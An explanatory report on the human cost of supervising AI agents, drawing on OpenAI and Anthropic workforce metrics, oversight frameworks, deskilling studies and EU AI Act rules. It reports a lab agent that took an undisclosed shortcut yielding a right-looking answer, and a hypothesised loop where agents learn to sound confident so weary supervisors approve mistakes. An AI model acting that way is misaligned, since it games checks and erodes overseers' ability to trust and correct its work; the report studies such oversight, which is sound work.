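In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that, of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that these are percentages of the tasks that researchers delegated, not of everything they do.

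This is good evidence that the average delegated task needs less help, but the number of tasks needing help may still have grown. In March, 77 of every 100 delegated tasks either failed or needed a person, compared with 54 in October. If researchers delegated over about 43% more tasks in October than in March, the total number of these cases rose. Agent running time at OpenAI more than tripled relative to human labor between late spring and mid-August. Longer tasks and subagents account for some of that increase, but growth of less than 43% in the number of delegated tasks would be surprising.

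Even a task that an agent finishes unaided takes some human time. If the engineer's agent never stopped to ask her a question and never needed correcting, she would still spend 3 minutes on instructions, 1 on permission prompts and 6 on review. Thirty such tasks a day would take her five hours.

The success rate can change even if agents stay the same, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. If researchers delegated more monitoring and relatively less inference code, the average success rate would rise.

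This simplified example has only those two kinds of task. The October success rates are OpenAI's, and the other figures are invented to match the overall rise:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, share of tasks | 20% | 39% |
| Monitoring, success rate | 55% | 79% |
| Inference code, share of tasks | 80% | 61% |
| Inference code, success rate | 15% | 25% |
| **Overall success rate** | **23%** | **46%** |

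If researchers had kept delegating the same mix of tasks as in March, October's overall rate would have been 36%. Better agents would therefore explain 13 of the 23 percentage points, and the change in tasks would explain the other 10.

The doubling could also understate how much agents improved. OpenAI says that researchers have begun to delegate higher-level and longer tasks, and they may also have chosen harder ones within the two-to-four-hour range. Outsiders could correct for this if OpenAI published the success rate and the number of tasks for each kind of work in each month.

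Task length is also an estimate. In the September report, it is the time OpenAI thinks a person would need, rather than a measured time. If a later method rated 90-minute tasks as taking two hours, easier work would move into the two-to-four-hour group and that group's success rate would rise. These estimates become harder to check as people stop doing such tasks by hand.

The value of a typical task can change, so comparing minutes of supervision per task can miss a fall in the burden. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions with freelance job postings and estimated that the typical task became about 25% more valuable in the seven months to April 2026. If supervising a task took 20 minutes throughout, human time per dollar of work would have fallen by 20%.

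### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic's staff face the same problem of scale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains the calculation behind the six-to-one ratio. The calculation adds up the running time of interactive sessions (those an employee directs), leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. If they worked 50 hours, the ratio would be 4.8 to one. If the running time includes shorter waits, when the agent was doing nothing, removing them would lower the ratio further. The ratio can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 3.1, because OpenAI counted only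 its research organization and Anthropic counted the whole company.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents in these interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, or four hours of waiting for each hour of work. In the earlier queueing example, four agents spend about 40% of their time waiting, including the time the engineer spends dealing with them.

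Idle agents do not necessarily mean that people are overloaded. If the engineer opened another session and forgot about it until the evening, the idle share would rise without adding to her burden. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take, at an ordinary reading speed, to read everything the agents wrote. For non-technical employees, it would take half the work week. This is the estimated time needed to check everything, not the time employees actually spent checking. Much of an agent's output may not be worth reading, and reading a contract closely enough to find a mistake takes longer than reading it once.

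### What "meta-work" includes

The finding closest to a measure of supervision is the rise in what Wilmers and colleagues call *meta-work*. It grew from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22% in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), gives the fullest account of meta-work, which covers building tools to manage agents, writing standing instructions, designing dashboards and arranging for agents to check one another. Most of the growth came from managing agents, for instance by writing specifications for a group of them or monitoring their progress.

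Meta-work is therefore both broader and narrower than the oversight burden. It includes building tools that may reduce later supervision, but it probably leaves out most of the approving, answering and correcting that people do during an ordinary coding session. It also can't include anything they do outside Claude, such as reading an agent's code in another program.

The share of sessions that are meta-work doesn't measure hours. If the total number of sessions doubled over those six months, the number of meta-work sessions more than quadrupled. But Claude does part of the managing in these sessions, so a long one might need only a few minutes of a person's attention.

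Some of this work saves time later. Suppose the engineer spends two hours building an automatic check that shortens her reviews from 6 minutes to 4. At 30 tasks a day, she recovers the two hours in two days and then saves an hour every day. Her share of meta-work would be unusually high for those first two days, and researchers who stopped measuring then would wrongly conclude that supervision was taking up more and more of her time.

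Two other figures are weaker evidence that people are doing more managing. In an April survey, 20% of answers to an open question about how AI had changed people's daily work described a shift "from actually doing work to managing Claudes". The median Anthropic employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, but the company tripled in size during that year, and growing companies tend to need more meetings.

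The study has better evidence on output. Code commits per engineer rose fivefold in six months. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet, adjusting for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose quickly after adoption. They caution that "tool adoption is not random", because engineers may start using agents just when they take on work suited to agents.

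One study found no significant difference in quality between code that agents wrote and code that people wrote by hand. It compared code from the same employee, month and part of the codebase, and measured quality by how much of the code someone deleted or reversed within 90 days.

The same failure rate means more failures if there is more code. If people reverse 2% of changes, an engineer who goes from 10 changes a week to 50 would go from one reversal every five weeks to one a week. If people also check agents' code less carefully, some faulty changes will go unnoticed for more than 90 days and count as successes.

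### Does supervision shrink or move?

One reading of this evidence is that supervision decreases as agents become more reliable. Unaided success doubled at OpenAI, and interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* shows that between February and August 2025, human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the number of actions Claude took in a row rose from 9.8 to 21.2. The tasks became more complex over the same period, so easier work does not explain the decline.

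The other reading is that people supervise fewer but harder decisions, and that supervision grows with the amount of work. Hochstein connects Anthropic's experience to the idea that new automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. This idea is central to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise. As simple requests stop needing attention, those that still need it will therefore tend to be ones only an expert can judge. These were mostly conversations, though, and following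 up is easier in a chat than after an agent has worked alone for hours.

There is stronger evidence that the amount of work is growing. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

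Part of that tenfold rise could come from people using Codex more. If one request in 100 is for such a long task, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one for a long task, and someone who makes 100 has about a 63% chance. The share of requests that are for long tasks would better measure how ambitious people have become.

Both readings can be right because they mostly concern different quantities. The first is about supervision time per task, which has very probably fallen for work of a given difficulty. The second is about supervision time per person-day, which depends on how much people delegate. It is harder to tell whether the amount of delegated work will keep growing faster than supervision time per task falls.

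Whether the supervision burden falls as agents gain autonomy depends on the kind of work. An accounts department that handles 500 invoices a month won't receive more just because its agent improves, so better agents should reduce the time it spends supervising. Software and research have no such limit, because there is nearly always another feature to build or experiment to run. AI companies also have unusually cheap access to agents and strong reasons to use them. One Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to work fast and use Claude for everything. We would most expect supervision to grow at these companies, so their experience may exaggerate what will happen elsewhere.

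Even there, supervision can't grow forever, because people have limited time. Once the engineer's day is full, further improvements can help her finish more tasks, but she can't spend much more time supervising.

Cost can also limit the number of tasks. According to the September report, computing power constrains research and may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. If the engineer's employer could afford only 20 tasks a day, the better agent would save her 100 minutes, as in the second column of the opening table.

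### Data that would separate the explanations

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI research and how human oversight changes as it does. It distinguishes *oversight demand*, how much oversight the work needs, from *oversight capacity*, how much people could provide with their expertise, time and tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight the work actually gets. A gap can remain even when there is spare capacity, because a company may decide that using it is too expensive.

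More reliable agents reduce the demand for human supervision, but faster agents increase it by producing more work to check. Automation can also free researchers to do more checking. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might instead use that time to make AI more capable, which could increase the demand further.

In these terms, the half-week of reading at Anthropic is a rough estimate of demand, and a falling number of interventions could mean either that demand fell or that the gap widened. This adds a third explanation to the two readings, which is that people are checking less than they should. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

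| Measurement | Supervision shrinks | Supervision moves and grows | People check too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, for the same kind of task | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Time per intervention | Stays about the same | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Share of the workday spent supervising | Falls | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Share of accepted work with errors | Falls or stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |

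The first row, time per task, can't distinguish them, although it is what most trials of AI tools measure. The other rows would require at least two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. One is how researchers divide their time. Chan and colleagues consider this among the more feasible metrics for companies to start with, and suggest that outside groups could build the time-tracking software. The other is a retrospective on how effective oversight was, including the defects later found in AI-written work. They rank this as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, but without it a company couldn't tell whether the agent was reliable or its supervisor was negligent.

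Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking which actions agents have permission to take and how often people use AI for high-stakes decisions. Both would help explain a change in supervision time. If approvals fell in the same month that a company let its agents change live databases without asking, the decline would reflect the new policy, whether or not the agents had become more reliable. Chan and colleagues say that a rise in both high-stakes use and defects could be a serious cause for concern.

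Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations monitor such metrics using its internal data, which would make the results more credible.

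Even good records would leave the cause uncertain, because companies adopt new agents while also hiring people, changing their rules and taking on different work. An experiment could separate these causes, but it would have to be larger than the trials that assign AI task by task. Those trials fix the list of tasks in advance, so they can show that each task takes less time but not that people respond by delegating more.

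A company could instead give a new agent to a random half of its teams and leave the rest with the old one for two months. It would record each person's total supervision time and how many tasks they delegated, and later audit a sample of the accepted work from both groups. It would also have to time the reviews people do for other teams, because if teams with the new agent sent their extra code to the comparison group for review, that group would look slower.

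## Finding people able to supervise

The engineer could do each task herself in 45 minutes, so she knows what good work looks like. A company that wants to delegate more needs other people who can judge the work, and must give them the means to do so. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, lists four things a supervisor needs. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on routine research tasks.

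- *Knowledge* is understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The engineer should know, for instance, that her agent guesses when her instructions leave something out.
- *Observation* is being able to see and interpret what the agent did, including its assumptions and intermediate steps.
- *Control* is being able to direct the agent and set limits, such as keeping it away from the payment code.
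- *Intervention* is being able to step in before a mistake spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. But an approval prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh found that the agents they observed mostly offered ways to intervene and did less to support knowledge and observation.

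### A right answer from the wrong method

One of the laboratory's tasks shows what can happen without observation. Researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. It used one fly's data for the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging those results.

That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Suppose three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimeters per second. The average is 10, so an agent that reports the middle fly's speed gets the right answer. If the fastest fly moves at 20 instead, the average is 12, but the agent still reports 10.

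A full record doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Passi and Singh describe a group of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A well-chosen check can be much quicker than reading a record like that. One researcher in the laboratory checked for earlier mistakes by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks.

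But that plot can look fine when the agent's labels are off by one video frame. The labels can shift when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. A supervisor has to know about that kind of mistake to look for it. These examples come from a team whose job was to examine agents closely, so they don't show how often such failures occur. Most users would have less time to find them.

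### How much expertise helps

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow.

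The strictest measure, verified success, required evidence such as passing tests or the user confirming that the work was correct. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached it 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the task, among other things.

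Having a programming job mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels, which is encouraging for a company that can't find enough experts.

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert's prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. The extra output is useful if it is right, but it gives the expert over five times as much text to check.

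### Directing an agent and catching its errors

Anthropic's results show how well people get work done with an agent, but not how well they catch its errors. If an agent's code passes its tests but contains a fault the user never notices, the session can still count as a verified success. The expertise rating is also partly circular. Claude based it on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom, all of which may look better when a session is going well.

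*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited the code, while the others had a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. Afterwards, every student answered questions about their own code.

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their code much less. Among them, novices produced code as accurate as the experts' but scored lower on the questions. An employer could not have told from the finished games alone which students understood their code.

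The students had to answer without looking at their full code, so the test partly measured memory. A supervisor can normally reread the code, and answering questions about it isn't the same as finding a fault. The study shows that good results are poor evidence of understanding, but not how many errors these students would miss. Planting errors, as described earlier, would measure that directly.

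The test should also match the person's role. An accountant supervising the invoice download might notice that it handles refunds incorrectly but miss that it lets one customer open another's invoices. The engineer might do the reverse. Each could direct the agent successfully and still be the wrong person to approve the whole feature.

### The argument that supervision wears down the supervisor

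Even if a company finds capable supervisors, their skills may decline. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes critical judgment, knowledge of the subject and awareness of what the agent is doing. But people who delegate the work practice these skills less, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators, and routine approvals encourage quick decisions.

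Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could make itself worse. Companies may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well and use them to train or evaluate the next version. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the next agent may learn to sound more confident, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. They present this as a possible failure and don't show that it has happened.

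Their argument combines several effects that need different evidence. A supervisor can become inattentive for an afternoon, lose a skill she once had, or never acquire it. A break might restore her attention, but if newer staff never acquired the skill, a company would have nobody to promote when its experienced staff retire.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

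The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

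But this was a comparison over time, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients and the pace of work may have been different. Detection rates also fell most at the two centers where they had been highest, as we would expect if those earlier rates were partly luck.

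The detection rate in examinations with AI is another reason for caution. It was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. Loss of skill alone would not easily explain a lower rate when the doctors had help, but a change in patients or workload could lower the rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

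*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill this way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then reported a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

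| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last stages. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. They may therefore have had a modest lasting loss, but probably not one as large as the Polish estimate. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

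Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce performance only for as long as people keep using it. If so, the reduction could persist for an engineer who uses agents every day. Neither study measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes, which is closer to the engineer's work.

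### Evidence from programmers

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger. In a randomized trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

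The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most relevant to supervision. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked only conceptual questions, requested explanations along with code, or had the assistant write the code and then asked about it averaged 65% or more. Those who left the writing or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40%. But people chose their own approach, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that these groups are too small to support strong conclusions.

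The trial lasted about an hour and used a chatbot, so it can't show that experienced engineers forget what they know after months of using agents. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) gives one reason to think they might. Engineers reported that when working with AI, they less often break problems into parts, use debugging tools or read documentation. But these self-reports describe practice and don't measure skill. Nobody appears to have tested the same programmers before and after a long period of working with agents.

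### Practice, rotation and better tools

Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to limit the damage. People could regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and share long shifts. An interface could prompt a supervisor to record her view before she sees the agent's recommendation. A company could give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. *Agents That Teach* (2026) suggests designing coding agents to help developers keep learning as they work.

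Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions the person has to authorize. They accept that better tools are necessary, but say that no interface can make up for a supervisor who is exhausted or lacks the right skills.

Practice adds little time to the day. If the engineer did one of her 20 daily tasks by hand, it would take her 45 minutes instead of 20, and her daily total would rise from 400 minutes to 425. That seems a reasonable precaution for someone whose judgment the company relies on, but there is no good evidence yet on how much practice is enough. A company could find out by giving some engineers a regular day without agents and comparing their catch rates with those of the other engineers after six months.

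### Eight tutors over three months

People also have to be willing to keep supervising. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behavior.

The workload was manageable, and the tutors had enough freedom in how they did the work. But the repetition wore on them, and one tutor described it as "like a chore". They also couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, and they disagreed about how the assistant should behave. The task gave them little contact with students or with one another. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since the point of the job was to help students.

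In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What tutors could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by features such as length | Made the work more varied; among the most valued changes |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to the other tutors | Created a sense of community; also among the most valued |
| Feedback inbox | Receive comments on their own reviews | Helped, but tutors wanted comments more often |
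| Revised assistant | See their comments change its behavior | Helped, but happened only once |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to get second opinions |
| Student messaging | Write to a student about a mistake | Allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors felt more competent at the task, and the other's rating stayed the same. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't solve this if the comments rarely reach the assistant. Someone in charge also has to decide what counts as a good answer, since an interface can't. Without an agreed standard, no one can calculate a catch rate.

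The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks and received all six changes together, so the study can't reliably separate the effects of each change. It also didn't measure whether tutors caught more mistakes. Still, it suggests that a company should show supervisors what happened to the faults they reported. The engineer sees the result immediately when her agent corrects the invoice download, but someone who reviews a sample of another team's work may never find out.

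### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade exams. A coding agent that adds an invoice download would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly about how companies build these systems. Companies must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for problems and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to override or stop it, and remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much. These duties largely overlap with Passi and Singh's four requirements.

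Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Assigning a junior employee who isn't allowed to stop the system would not meet this requirement.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

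Neither article sets a general staffing level, a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate. Article 26 leaves organizations free to arrange their own resources. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

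Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Suppose a company gives one trained person the authority to reject any decision by a hiring system, but she has 1,000 decisions to review in an eight-hour day, or about 29 seconds for each. The articles set no minimum time per decision, so a regulator would have to argue that the oversight was not effective or that she lacked the necessary support.

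### How many people a company needs

Passi and Singh recommend that organizations treat oversight as part of the job, with its own time, training and staff. The engineer's 400 minutes of supervision a day leave her 80 minutes for meetings, messages and breaks, so one person can do the work only if she is never away.

Suppose the company delegates 20 tasks on each of 250 working days a year. The engineer takes 25 days of leave, is ill for five and spends ten in training, which leaves 210 days. The company might want to keep her workload below 70%, or 336 minutes a day, the level at which performance began to suffer in the missile research, and give her one day a week without agents to maintain her skills.

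| Conditions, added one at a time | Supervising days per person | Minutes per day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absences | 250 | 400 | 1.0 |
| Leave, illness and training | 210 | 400 | 1.2 |
| No more than 70% of the day | 210 | 336 | 1.4 |
| One day a week without agents | 168 | 336 | 1.8 |

The last figure is too high if she does some of the same tasks herself on her days without agents. At 45 minutes each, she could finish ten a day by hand, and the company would need about 1.5 people.

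Software that approves routine actions would reduce these numbers only slightly, because permission prompts take 20 of the 400 minutes. Having a colleague do the six-minute reviews would increase the numbers. If the colleague needed two extra minutes per task to learn what the engineer had asked for, the team would spend another 40 minutes a day.

If agents run around the clock and someone must always be available to supervise them, a company needs at least 5.2 people to keep one supervisor on duty, even if the agents rarely need help. A year has 8,760 hours, and a person who works 210 eight-hour days covers 1,680 of them. The company can avoid most of this staffing cost if its agents can safely stop and wait until morning.
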